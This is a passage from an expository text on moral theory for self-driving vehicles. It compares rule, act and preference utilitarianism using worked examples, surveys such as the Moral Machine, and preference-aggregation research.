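A rule utilitarian assesses the helmet policy as a whole, including its effect on riders' habits, which an act utilitarian judging a single crash can ignore. A policy running in a million vehicles could change what riders wear. With the invented numbers used earlier, always hitting the helmeted rider saves 0.075 lives per encounter compared with tossing a coin. If a country has ten such encounters a year, the policy saves 0.75 lives a year. Suppose the country's helmeted riders also have 1,000 other crashes a year, in which a helmet cuts the chance of death from 0.35 to 0.20. If the policy led one in 200 of these riders to stop wearing a helmet, about five of those other crashes would involve a rider without one, and the 0.75 extra deaths would cancel the saving.

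### The theory in its own texts

George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that people should frame general rules for the good of mankind, but then let the rules shape their conduct. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people should refrain from some acts that would do good in the case at hand, because such acts would do harm if people generally practised them. But he also thought it could be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, and scholars still disagree about whether he was a rule utilitarian.

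According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), early versions of the theory favoured the rules that would have the best consequences if people complied with them. Richard Brandt and others also counted the burden of teaching the rules. In the encyclopedia's example, a simple code is worth n once people accept it, and a more demanding code is worth n + 5. If the burden of teaching them is 1 and 7 respectively, the simple code is better, at n − 1 against n − 2.

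The best-known recent version is Hooker's, which he defended in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In a later essay, *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he says that wrongness depends on the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value for well-being if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means acquiring the beliefs and motives that go with it, so the test also counts effects such as the reassurance people get from knowing that others accept the rule. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, which a strict rule utilitarian would not.

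Popular accounts of self-driving vehicles have sometimes misdescribed rule utilitarianism. Windsor (2015), in *Will your self-driving car be programmed to kill you?*, quotes Ameen Barghi, who had helped lead his university's bioethics debating team. Barghi says that rule utilitarians must always pick the most utilitarian action whatever the circumstances, whereas act utilitarians treat each situation as a special case. By Hooker's definition, the first description is wrong. Act utilitarianism requires always picking the act with the best consequences, and Hooker denies that this would be the best rule for people to internalise. Barghi is right that act utilitarians judge each case separately, but they apply the same standard every time.

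Windsor interprets the rule as counting the individuals and benefiting the majority, which fits neither theory because it ignores probabilities. On the two-way street, braking endangers two people and each of the other manoeuvres endangers three, but braking has the highest expected number of deaths.

### Rule selection as a design problem

The economist John Harsanyi stated rule utilitarianism in a form that engineers can use. His essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) treats a moral decision as the choice of a strategy, which assigns an action to every situation an agent might face. A strategy must assign the same action to any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. This describes a vehicle's planner well, since it has to respond the same way to a child and a shadow if they produce the same sensor data.

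Harsanyi then compares how the two theories choose a strategy. An act utilitarian treats everyone else's strategy as fixed and looks for the best response to it. Rule utilitarians look for the one strategy that would do the most good if all of them followed it, and treat only the strategies of non-utilitarians as fixed. For a fleet, the designer's task is to find the rule set with the lowest total harm:

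yearly harm of a rule set = Σ over all kinds of situation (how often each arises once people know the rules × expected harm when vehicles follow them)

A full version of the formula would also count delay, comfort and the cost of introducing the rules. The formula differs from the act-utilitarian sum because the number of emergencies depends on the rules. This is true even though Harsanyi treats other people's strategies as fixed, because a strategy can include a response to information. For example, a pedestrian whose strategy is to cross whenever cars are sure to stop will cross more often after learning that they always do.

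Harsanyi assumes that everyone knows the rules, since anyone could in principle work out which ones are best. Real pedestrians won't do this calculation, but they can learn about the rules by watching vehicles and reading reports of crashes. The assumption also rules out deceiving the public about the rules. For example, a manufacturer could announce that its vehicles always brake but secretly program them to mount the pavement, which would reduce deaths without changing anyone's behaviour. An act utilitarian could object only to side effects, such as the damage if the secret came out. Rule utilitarians who require moral rules to be fit for public knowledge would reject the scheme even if it stayed secret.

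### Coordination and reliable expectations

Harsanyi's main example of coordination is a vote. A thousand people strongly favour a measure, voting is slightly inconvenient, and they expect about 800 votes against. An act utilitarian will vote only if her vote is likely to be decisive, which requires exactly 800 other supporters to vote. Since that is very unlikely, most act utilitarians stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians must all follow the same strategy, so they can choose only between everybody voting and nobody voting, and they all vote.

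In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) describes a driver behind a slow truck who should accelerate only if she also changes lanes. She controls both actions, but when two vehicles must coordinate, each controls only its own. Suppose two self-driving vehicles meet head-on in a narrow lane, and each can pull over to its own left or right. They pass safely if both go right or both go left, so if each chooses at random, they collide half the time. Better injury predictions would not help, since the best side for each depends entirely on which side the other chooses. A shared rule to keep right solves the problem. Act utilitarians would follow the rule once they expected others to do so, but their calculations alone give them no reason to expect others to keep right rather than left.

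Harsanyi thought that the effects of rules on expectations and incentives mattered even more than coordination. A single broken promise does little damage to trust, so an act utilitarian will break one for a slightly better result. But if everyone knew this was allowed, they would be less willing to rely on promises or to work for a promised reward. Pedestrians rely on vehicles staying off the pavement in much the same way. Although one swerve onto it changes almost nobody's habits, a known policy of swerving gives everyone who walks there a reason to worry about passing vehicles.

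### The two-way street across a fleet

On the two-way street, mounting the pavement causes an expected 0.24 deaths and braking causes 0.41, so each swerve prevents an expected 0.17 deaths. Suppose a fleet whose known policy is to brake has 1,000 such emergencies a year. The table gives the expected deaths under that policy and under a known policy of mounting the pavement, which may make people step out more often.

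| Known policy | Emergencies | Passengers | Pedestrians who stepped out | Bystanders | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 0 | 410 |
| Mount the pavement, no change in behaviour | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 240 |
| Mount the pavement, 50% more emergencies | 1,500 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 360 |
| Mount the pavement, 71% more emergencies | 1,710 | 34 | 34 | 342 | 410 |
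| Mount the pavement, twice as many emergencies | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 480 |

The policies break even when emergencies rise by a factor of 0.41 / 0.24, or about 1.71. Above that, the rule-utilitarian vehicle stays in its lane. Crossing into the oncoming lane results in 0.29 expected deaths, so as a policy it is worse than braking once emergencies rise by more than 41%.

At the break-even point, a policy of mounting the pavement kills about 342 bystanders a year, while a policy of braking kills none. A strict rule utilitarian still has no reason to prefer either policy, because the totals are equal. Rule utilitarians protect bystanders only as far as the consequences of a known policy require.

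The pavement policy cuts the pedestrian's own chance of death from 0.40 to 0.02, which seems a strong incentive to step out. But many people step out because they have not seen the vehicle or have misjudged its speed, and the policy would have little influence on them. If 800 of the 1,000 emergencies were mistakes like these, the other 200 would have to rise to about 910 for the total to increase by 71%. Bystanders would also adapt, perhaps by keeping away from the kerb, or the city might install bollards. Either would reduce the deaths, with some expense or inconvenience.

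### How pedestrians respond to cautious vehicles

The best-known argument that pedestrians would take advantage of cautious vehicles comes from a game-theory model in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018). The model treats an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. A pedestrian who steps out avoids a short wait but risks being hit, so the choice depends on how likely the driver is to stop. Self-driving vehicles are risk-averse by design, so the model suggests that pedestrians could step out with impunity.

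In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball writes that on most streets today pedestrians give way to cars even when they have priority. A vehicle that always gave way would therefore change behaviour just by obeying the existing rule. UC Santa Cruz, his employer when the paper appeared, also reported his predictions that self-driving vehicles could be slow in urban traffic, which might discourage people from adopting them, and that neighbourhoods might become better places to walk. A rule utilitarian would count better walking conditions as a benefit, even though they would come from pedestrians exploiting the vehicles' caution.

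The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out a condition in the paper, that pedestrians have to be able to tell which cars are self-driving. While human drivers share the road, pedestrians who are unsure may keep waiting at the kerb, so a policy could have little effect on their behaviour at first and much more once most cars drive themselves.

The model supports the direction of the effect but not a figure such as 71%. It also concerns ordinary yielding, where the vehicle has time to stop. Learning that vehicles stop at crosswalks does not teach people that vehicles will swerve when they cannot stop. To estimate the number in the fleet calculation, researchers would have to compare how often people step out too late for a vehicle to stop, before and after a known change in emergency behaviour. Until someone does that, the case for braking depends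 on a response from pedestrians that is plausible but has not been measured.

### Exceptions and the collapse into act utilitarianism

In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons argued that one form of rule utilitarianism requires exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism. If breaking a rule would do more good in some type of case, a rule with an exception for that type would have better consequences. Adding every such exception produces a rule that always requires the best act.

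The fleet shows how this could happen. Suppose the pavement is empty in 600 of the 1,000 emergencies. Mounting an empty pavement causes an expected 0.04 deaths, 0.02 each for the passenger and the pedestrian. A rule to brake unless the pavement is empty leads to 24 + 164 = 188 deaths, compared with 410 if the vehicles always brake. If the rule also lets them mount an occupied pavement when the total risk is lower than braking, deaths fall to 24 + 96 = 120, and the vehicles do what act-utilitarian ones would do on this street.

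Rule utilitarians can reply that each exception must also pass the test of being publicly known. The exception for an empty pavement leaves pedestrians there as safe as before, if the sensors work. The exception for an occupied pavement means that nobody there can count on staying out of the vehicle's path. It would also cause more deaths than it prevents if emergencies rose by a further 57%. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) rejected the claim, associated with both Brandt and Lyons, that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. He thought the main difference came from expectations and incentives, but argued that coordination alone is enough to make the theories diverge.

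Hooker's other replies depend partly on human limitations. He argues that endlessly qualified rules would be too hard to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person tempted to steal can easily decide that one of many exceptions applies. A vehicle has no such temptation, and copying a complicated rule to a million vehicles is easy. In a footnote to his definition, Hooker excludes future generations living after any development that makes complex codes much easier to internalise. He means generations of people, but the same reasoning applies to software. The best moral code for vehicles is probably more complicated than the best one for drivers, and therefore closer to act utilitarianism.

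The code should still be moderately simple. Other road users have to anticipate what a vehicle will do, and they can't learn hundreds of exceptions. Regulators have to test the code, and a rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations. A long list of exceptions also reintroduces temptation, because it gives the manufacturer many opportunities to favour buyers. The case for simplicity would weaken if testing improved.

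### Following a rule when breaking it would do more good

Suppose the fleet has adopted braking because a known policy of swerving would lead to more emergencies, but in a particular emergency, mounting the pavement would be expected to kill fewer people. J. J. C. Smart thought a utilitarian who obeys a rule in such a case is guilty of "rule worship". Since the purpose of the rule was to do good, he saw no rational basis for following it when the agent knows that breaking it would do more good.

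Philosophers also describe the problem as incoherence. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Wiland's complaint that it seems "rather arbitrary" to justify rules by the good they produce but refuse to judge acts the same way. Hooker answers that rule-consequentialists need not aim to maximise the good. They can aim to act in ways they could defend impartially to anyone, and accept his theory as the best account of which rules are impartially justified. This is consistent, but it moves the theory's foundation away from utilitarianism, so a rule utilitarian like Harsanyi, who starts from total utility, cannot use it as easily.

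Harsanyi's defenders can reply differently when software does the driving. A human driver can accept a rule and later break it, so there are two decisions to criticise. A vehicle's designer makes only one, because a vehicle that will swerve whenever swerving looks better already has the swerving policy. No designer can make a vehicle brake reliably and also get the benefit of the exceptional swerves. If braking is the better policy, adopting it means accepting 0.17 more expected deaths in today's emergency.

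That reply does not justify following a rule when doing so would lead to disaster. Hooker's best code includes a rule to break the others when necessary to prevent disaster. His example is taking someone's car without permission to reach a nuclear plant in time to shut it down. The exception applies only when a great deal is at stake.

Philosophers disagree about how much the vagueness of "disaster" matters. According to the encyclopedia, Fiona Woollard thinks it does not weaken the theory. But a programmer has to choose a threshold. If a vehicle could leave its lane only to prevent at least one expected death, it would brake on the two-way street but swerve to avoid killing five people in a crowd. A threshold of zero would make it an act-utilitarian vehicle. The designer can choose the threshold like any other rule, by comparing the total harm that each one would cause if it were publicly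 known.

### Human drivers who follow other rules

A code that works well when everyone follows it may be dangerous when only some do. For example, self-driving vehicles could pass through a junction in assigned time slots without stopping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this rule causes 1 death per 100 million crossings when the other vehicle also follows it, but 50 when the other vehicle has a human driver who doesn't. Slowing and giving way causes 5 in either case. If a share s of traffic follows the slot rule, the rule causes 50 − 49s deaths per 100 million crossings, which is lower than 5 only when s is above about 92%.

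Hooker's test assumes that the overwhelming majority accept a code, partly because a code designed for perfect compliance would have no rules for dealing with offenders. The encyclopedia suggests a figure of about 90%, but describes any exact number as somewhat arbitrary. In the example, a designer who assumed 90% would reject the slot rule because it would result in 5.9 deaths, while one who assumed 95% would install it because the figure would be 3.45. Installing the rule would be disastrous in a city where only 1% of traffic follows it, whichever percentage the designer had assumed.

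Holly Smith raised the further difficulty that a code's value also depends on the behavior of people who don't follow it. A vehicle would need different safety distances around human drivers who brake late than around those who stop unpredictably. Some philosophers therefore judge a code by the effects of trying to teach it to everyone, including cases where the teaching fails. For vehicles, the teaching works almost perfectly within the fleet but has no direct effect on human drivers.

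Harsanyi's approach suits mixed traffic better than a fixed percentage does, because it takes the behaviour of people outside the scheme as given. The designer chooses the best common rule for the vehicles under her control, using data on how humans really drive. The rule can depend on the surroundings, so that vehicles use slots only at junctions with no human-driven cars. This solves the practical problem, but the right code then changes with the share of self-driving vehicles and may differ between cities.

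### One designer or many

Programming a fleet is a single act that affects millions of trips, so an act-utilitarian designer, like a rule-utilitarian one, would count the extra people who step into the road because of the policy. A company or regulator that controlled every vehicle would choose the same policy under either theory, apart from the question of secrecy.

The argument fails when several companies each control part of the fleet. Suppose ten companies have equal shares and all their vehicles mount the pavement. Pedestrians cannot tell the brands apart, so the number of emergencies depends on the share x of vehicles that swerve. If none did, there would be 1,000 emergencies a year, and if all did, there would be 2,000. Assuming a steady increase in between, the expected number of deaths is:

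1,000 × (1 + x) × (0.41 − 0.17x)

With all ten companies swerving, there are 480 deaths. If one company switches to braking, emergencies fall only to 1,900, while each of that company's emergencies becomes deadlier. Deaths rise to 488, so an act-utilitarian company will not switch. If all ten switched, deaths would fall to 410. At least six would have to switch together for deaths to fall below 480.

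All ten companies want the same thing, and each calculates correctly, yet they keep the worse policy. This is Harsanyi's voting problem with companies instead of voters. Rule-utilitarian companies would compare only policies that all of them could follow, and would choose braking. Act-utilitarian companies could reach the same result by signing an agreement, and an act-utilitarian regulator could impose it. So rule utilitarianism still matters in practice for a single manufacturer, at least while no regulator sets a common policy.

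### Hare's two levels as a design

R. M. Hare, whose essay is also in Sen and Williams's collection, thought that act and rule utilitarians were describing different levels of moral thinking. At the first level, people follow fairly general principles that they can apply under stress. At the second, they have plenty of time and information, so they work out what would be best in specific cases and use the results to choose the principles used at the first level. Hare imagines an archangel with complete knowledge who can always think at the second level. Even the archangel would not bring up ordinary children to calculate every time, because the children would lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour.

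In a vehicle designed this way, the planner brakes, keeps its distance and gives way according to rules it cannot revise during a trip. The critical thinking happens offline, where engineers study recorded emergencies, simulate the alternatives and change the rules for the whole fleet. Hare also wants critical thinking when principles conflict or a case is highly unusual. A vehicle in traffic can't wait for a review, so it needs a fallback rule for those cases, such as braking in its lane and saving the data.

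Hare says reviewers should weight each case by how likely it is to occur. A change to following distance that saves 0.001 lives in each of 10,000 situations a year saves ten lives annually, while a change that saves five lives in a situation that arises once a decade saves half a life a year. If the two changes conflict, the first should take priority, however striking the second case is. Hare therefore gives fantastic examples very little influence over practical principles, and he would presumably treat most trolley cases the same way.

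He also explains why a correct exception can make a code worse. Educators who add a clause for a rare case may cause people to act wrongly in more common ones. The same can happen when a vehicle relies on a detector to recognize the rare case. Suppose that an exception allowing the vehicle to swerve would save five lives in one emergency out of 10,000, but that the software would wrongly apply it in ten of the others, causing an average of 0.6 additional deaths each time. The exception would save five lives but cause six deaths, so the code is better without it, even though swerving would be right in the rare case. A better detector could reverse that result, which is a reason to review the rules regularly.

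Hare's reasons for fixed principles apply only partly to machines. A vehicle has no self-interest to distort its calculations and can perform many of them in a tenth of a second. But its information is often poor, and other people need to know what to expect from it. Hare describes good principles as constantly evolving but stable on the whole. A software update can change how a million vehicles behave overnight, while the people around them take much longer to adjust, so the review should account for the harm that surprising them could cause.

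On Hare's view, the act that principles recommend may still turn out to be wrong. Suppose a car follows its fleet's rule to brake and kills a pedestrian, when swerving onto the pavement would have had a better outcome. Hare would say that braking was rational, because it was the act most likely to be right, but that it was not in fact right. Hooker would say that braking was right because the best code required it. The same software would satisfy both philosophers despite this disagreement.

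### Traffic law as the available code

Traffic law already has many of the features that a rule utilitarian looks for. It is public, drivers have learned it, and it solves coordination problems such as which side of the road to use. According to the encyclopedia, if two codes have equal expected value, the one closer to conventional morality is preferable, because large changes tend to have unexpected and usually bad consequences. This gives a designer a reason to start from traffic law and depart from it only where there is evidence that another rule would do better. Engineers would also have to translate the law into conditions that software can check.

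But traffic law was written for people, and the best code for a self-driving vehicle may differ from it. The vehicle might react faster than a human in some situations and have more trouble recognising a pedestrian in others, so the best following distance or speed near a school could be lower or higher than the one the law is based on. Designers most need an answer in emergencies such as the one on the two-way street, but the law leaves much to drivers' judgement in those cases.

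Written rules can also differ from the rules people follow. If Millard-Ball is right that pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, a vehicle that strictly obeys the law at crosswalks will introduce a new practice on many streets. That practice may be better, with shorter waits for pedestrians and slower traffic, but a rule utilitarian would have to compare its effects with those of the existing custom rather than assume it is better because it is the law.

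## What if the vehicle satisfied people's preferences?

The calculations for act and rule utilitarianism counted deaths, and the designer decided that every death should count as one. Preference utilitarians would look to what the people affected want instead, and give stronger wants more weight. The best-known defenders of the view are Hare, Harsanyi and the philosopher Peter Singer, though Singer later returned to the classical position that happiness is what ultimately matters. Hare's method was to imagine being each affected person in turn, with that person's own wants, and then to choose as if all those wants were one's own. For a vehicle, this gives a sum:

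value of a path = Σ over all people and outcomes (probability of the outcome × strength of the person's preference for or against it)

If the four people on the two-way street want to live equally strongly and want nothing else, this sum ranks the paths the same way as the expected number of deaths does, and the vehicle mounts the pavement. The theory makes a difference when people want different things. For example, some people dread paralysis almost as much as death and others don't, so their preferences, rather than the designer, would determine how much an injury counts relative to a death.

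The designer then has to find out what people want and, harder still, measure how much they want it on a scale that allows comparison between people. Economists often measure preferences by asking people which gambles they would accept. Suppose the passenger would accept up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to avoid a broken leg, and the bystander only up to 1 in 10,000. Relative to death, a broken leg is ten times worse for the passenger than for the bystander. But the designer can't tell from these answers whether the passenger minds broken legs more than the bystander does or minds death less.

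Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Software needs a number, and the obvious convention is to give everyone's death the same weight. This is reasonable, but it is the designer's moral decision, since no data about preferences can establish it.

### Letting the passenger choose

The passenger's preferences are the easiest to learn, because she can state them before the trip. An ethics setting is an adjustable parameter that determines how a vehicle weighs its passengers against other people. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed one such setting, an "ethical knob". Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the knob's three broad positions (altruistic, impartial and egoistic),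 which resemble the settings in the planner built by Tolksdorf and colleagues. In a continuous version, the passenger chooses how much her life counts relative to other people's, and the vehicle takes the path with the lowest weighted total of expected harm.

Suppose the passenger's life counts w times as much as anyone else's. The weighted totals for the two-way street are:

| Manoeuvre | Weighted total | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 20 |
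|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.40 + 0.01w | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.17 + 0.12w | 0.17 | 0.29 | 2.57 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.22 + 0.02w | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The vehicle crosses into the oncoming lane when w, the weight on the passenger's life relative to a stranger's, is below 0.5. It mounts the pavement when w is between 0.5 and 18, so a passenger who values her own life at ten times a stranger's gets the same path as an impartial one. Above 18, it brakes in its lane, which reduces her risk of death from 0.02 to 0.01 but adds 0.18 expected deaths among the others. Contissa and his co-authors wanted the law to limit the weight, so that a vehicle would not endanger pedestrians to spare its passenger a very small risk.

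The setting also affects people outside the vehicle in strange ways. The bystander is safe if the passenger is extremely selfish or fairly altruistic, but in danger if she is in between. The oncoming driver is in danger only when the passenger is altruistic. The passenger was thinking about herself and "other people" when she turned the knob, but in this emergency her setting also determined which of them to put at risk.

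A preference utilitarian has a deeper objection. The sum should count the pedestrian's wish to live at its actual strength, but the knob lets the passenger choose how much it counts. Nearly everyone cares more about their own life than a stranger's, so a high setting isn't evidence that this passenger wants to live more than the pedestrian does. A better argument for the knob is that people should be free to decide how they travel, but that is an argument about liberty, and it is weaker when the decision endangers others.

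Millan-Blanquel and her colleagues at the University of Sheffield propose letting the passenger choose from six moral settings instead of turning a dial: utilitarianism, distributive justice, two versions of deontology, altruism and ethical egoism. Each setting ranks the same eight concerns in a different order. The concerns are to harm as few people as possible, to inflict the least damage on any person, and to avoid harming passengers, people outside the vehicle, other vehicles with people in them, children or incapacitated passengers, animals, and objects. When the vehicle cannot avoid a collision, it compares the available manoeuvres using the chosen ranking and stored legal requirements.

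The concerns do not include probabilities, so applying them to the two-way street requires some interpretation. The table uses each setting's top concern, measured by the risk of death.

| Setting | Top concern | Path on the two-way street |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm the fewest people | Mount the pavement |
| Distributive justice | Least damage to any person | Cross into the oncoming lane |
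| Deontological | No harm to people outside | Cross into the oncoming lane |
| Kantian | No harm to people outside | Cross into the oncoming lane |
| Altruist | No harm to people outside | Cross into the oncoming lane |
| Egoist | No harm to passengers | Brake in lane |

Four of the six settings lead to the same path. Three of them do so because "people outside" means pedestrians and bystanders, while the oncoming driver comes under the lower-ranked concern for other vehicles. A vehicle with the deontological setting would therefore steer towards an uninvolved driver, which many deontologists would reject. The egoist setting might not be available here, because the Sheffield proposal allows it only when the vehicle has as many passengers as there are people at risk outside, on the ground that one life can't outweigh two.

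Millan-Blanquel and colleagues propose a design but leave simulations for later work, so they have no results yet. Their main argument for giving passengers a choice is that moral views differ between people and cultures, and the public may not accept what a panel of experts decides. This is a good reason to consult people, but it does not explain why the passenger alone should decide.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

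*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports the best-known evidence on how passengers would use such a choice. In six online surveys in 2015, it asked US residents about vehicles that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how vehicles should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85.

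Approval depended heavily on the number of lives saved. In a survey of 451 people, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Imagining a family member in the car with them lowered participants' ratings of the sacrifice's morality, but the ratings stayed above the midpoint.

Participants were reluctant, however, to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

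Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People want everyone else to have the harm-minimising vehicle while they ride in a protective one, and if everyone acts on that wish, nobody gets the traffic that most of them consider best. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller have argued for a single mandatory setting for this reason. But among Bonnefon's participants, average support for making the sacrifice compulsory was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving vehicle was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

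This reluctance could cause more deaths than the regulation prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's cars would kill 1,000 people a year if humans drove them all, 200 if all were self-driving and protective, and 190 if all were self-driving and harm-minimising. With half of the cars self-driving and protective, 600 people would die each year. A rule requiring the harm-minimising kind would save lives only if the self-driving share stayed above 49.4%. If that share fell to 40%, 676 people would die.

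The surveys probably exaggerate this effect. Participants imagined certain death for themselves or a relative, while a real buyer would face a tiny difference in a small risk. On the two-way street, the harm-minimising path raises the passenger's risk by one percentage point. Participants also stated their intentions without ever having had the chance to buy such a vehicle, and the researchers warned that public attitudes could change.

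For a preference utilitarian, the purchase answers are evidence of how strongly people want to protect themselves, which belongs in the sum. The approval answers are evidence of people's moral judgements about how vehicles should treat everyone. Adding the two together would count both a person's wish to survive and her opinion on whether that wish should prevail.

### Asking the whole world

The largest attempt to collect moral judgements about self-driving vehicles is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Each visitor saw pictures of a vehicle whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

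The site varied nine factors at once: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the vehicle had to swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed the probability that respondents would spare a character, averaged over the other factors.

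The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents spared younger characters about three times in four, a probability 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. About 490,000 people also reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference.

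Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, people were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

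The last result matters on the two-way street, where the pedestrian stepped out against the signal. A vehicle that followed local opinion might give her life less weight in one country than in another. A designer can't work out how much less from the data, however, because every outcome on the site was certain. Nobody had to compare a 0.40 chance of killing a careless pedestrian with a 0.20 chance of killing a bystander.

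The percentages don't measure strength of preference either. If everyone in a country slightly preferred sparing a child to sparing an adult, the child would be chosen every time, just as if everyone had a strong preference. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about priorities for kidney transplants. If people prefer a younger patient to an older one with a probability of 0.9, it does not follow that the younger patient is worth nine times as much.

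### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to build a system that could choose what a vehicle does in a dilemma. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their method learns a model of each person's preferences, combines the models into one, and applies a voting rule when a dilemma arises. They meant it only for emergencies that have no technical solution and that the law doesn't settle.

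The model gives each outcome x a score, θ · x. Here x is a list of features, such as how many people die and how old they are, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random variation to each score. With the amount of variation the researchers chose, the probability of preferring outcome a to outcome b is

P(a over b) = Φ(θ · a − θ · b)

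where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.5 between the scores gives a 69% chance of preferring the higher one, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. The system then averages everyone's weights to get a single θ for society.

The paper's main theorem largely spares the designer another moral choice, that of picking between voting rules, which often disagree about who has won. With models of this kind, the option with the highest average score always wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because people ranked it higher. The vehicle can therefore calculate one score for each path instead of holding an election among a million simulated voters.

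Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, with their models of preference, removing losing options cannot change the winner. This is useful for planners, which generate a different set of candidate paths in every cycle. A Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, lacks this property. Suppose half the voters rank five paths x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Path x wins with 6 points to y's 5. Without u and v, y would win by 3 points to 2, even though no voter had changed their mind about x and y.

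Both results apply after the system has averaged the voters into a single model, and the averaging is where minorities lose out. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups, each with identical views. Their measure is how often the minority gets its way in cases where the groups disagree. If α is the minority's share and φ is the angle between the two groups' lists of weights, their set-up implies that the averaged list lies at an angle β from the majority's, where

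tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins a fraction β/φ of the disputed cases. A minority of 30% wins about 28% of them when the angle is 60 degrees, 26% at 90 degrees and only 13% at 150 degrees. The more the groups disagree, the less the minority's views count.

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority could exaggerate its position to cancel out the minority's influence. In their model, whenever the groups settle into a stable pattern of strategic answers, the majority wins every dispute. A carmakers' association or a cyclists' group might coordinate its members' answers once people knew that the answers would control real vehicles, though millions of casual visitors to a website are unlikely to do so.

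One alternative is to pick a voter at random in each dilemma and follow her preferences. The 30% minority would then win 30% of the disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But two identical vehicles could act differently in identical emergencies, which makes them hard for other road users to predict and for regulators to test. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead studies fairness over a series of decisions. It trains a model of preferences for each country in the Moral Machine data, uses these as voters, and compares proportional voting rules with others over 100 rounds.

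Proportional influence is easier to defend for many small decisions than for a few fatal ones. A group that loses a vote on following distance can win a later one, but a bystander killed as a result of one decision is not compensated when a later decision favours bystanders. Who counts as a voter also matters, because if every country has one vote, a citizen of a small country has far more influence than a citizen of a large one.

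### Whether a survey can justify a policy

Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting by arguing that philosophers have disagreed about ethical principles for centuries, so an approximation that society accepts is the best standard available. They also quote Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who suggest that combining many people's moral views may give better results than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

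Mistakes cancel out only if they are independent. If 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge it separately, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if a common prejudice lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Moral Machine respondents spared executives more often than homeless people, and surveying more people would measure this tendency more precisely without making it more acceptable.

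Preference utilitarians face a further problem, because the respondents whose preferences they count were not in the street. Suppose two million people follow the news and would all like the careless pedestrian to bear the consequences of her own mistake. Each of these wishes might be only a ten-millionth as strong as a person's wish to live, but together they add up to 0.2 of a life. Mounting the pavement saves 0.17 expected deaths compared with braking, so these wishes would outweigh that saving and the vehicle would brake.

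The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preferences" for wishes about how other people fare, and argued that counting them gives some people more than their fair share of influence. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as malice and envy, but that wouldn't exclude the onlookers' wish, which could come from an honest belief about responsibility. A preference utilitarian who follows Dworkin and leaves out all external preferences could use little of the Moral Machine's data, since nearly all of it consists of opinions about what should happen to strangers. Some of those opinions may reflect what respondents would want for themselves as future pedestrians and passengers, but the site had no way to identify which ones.

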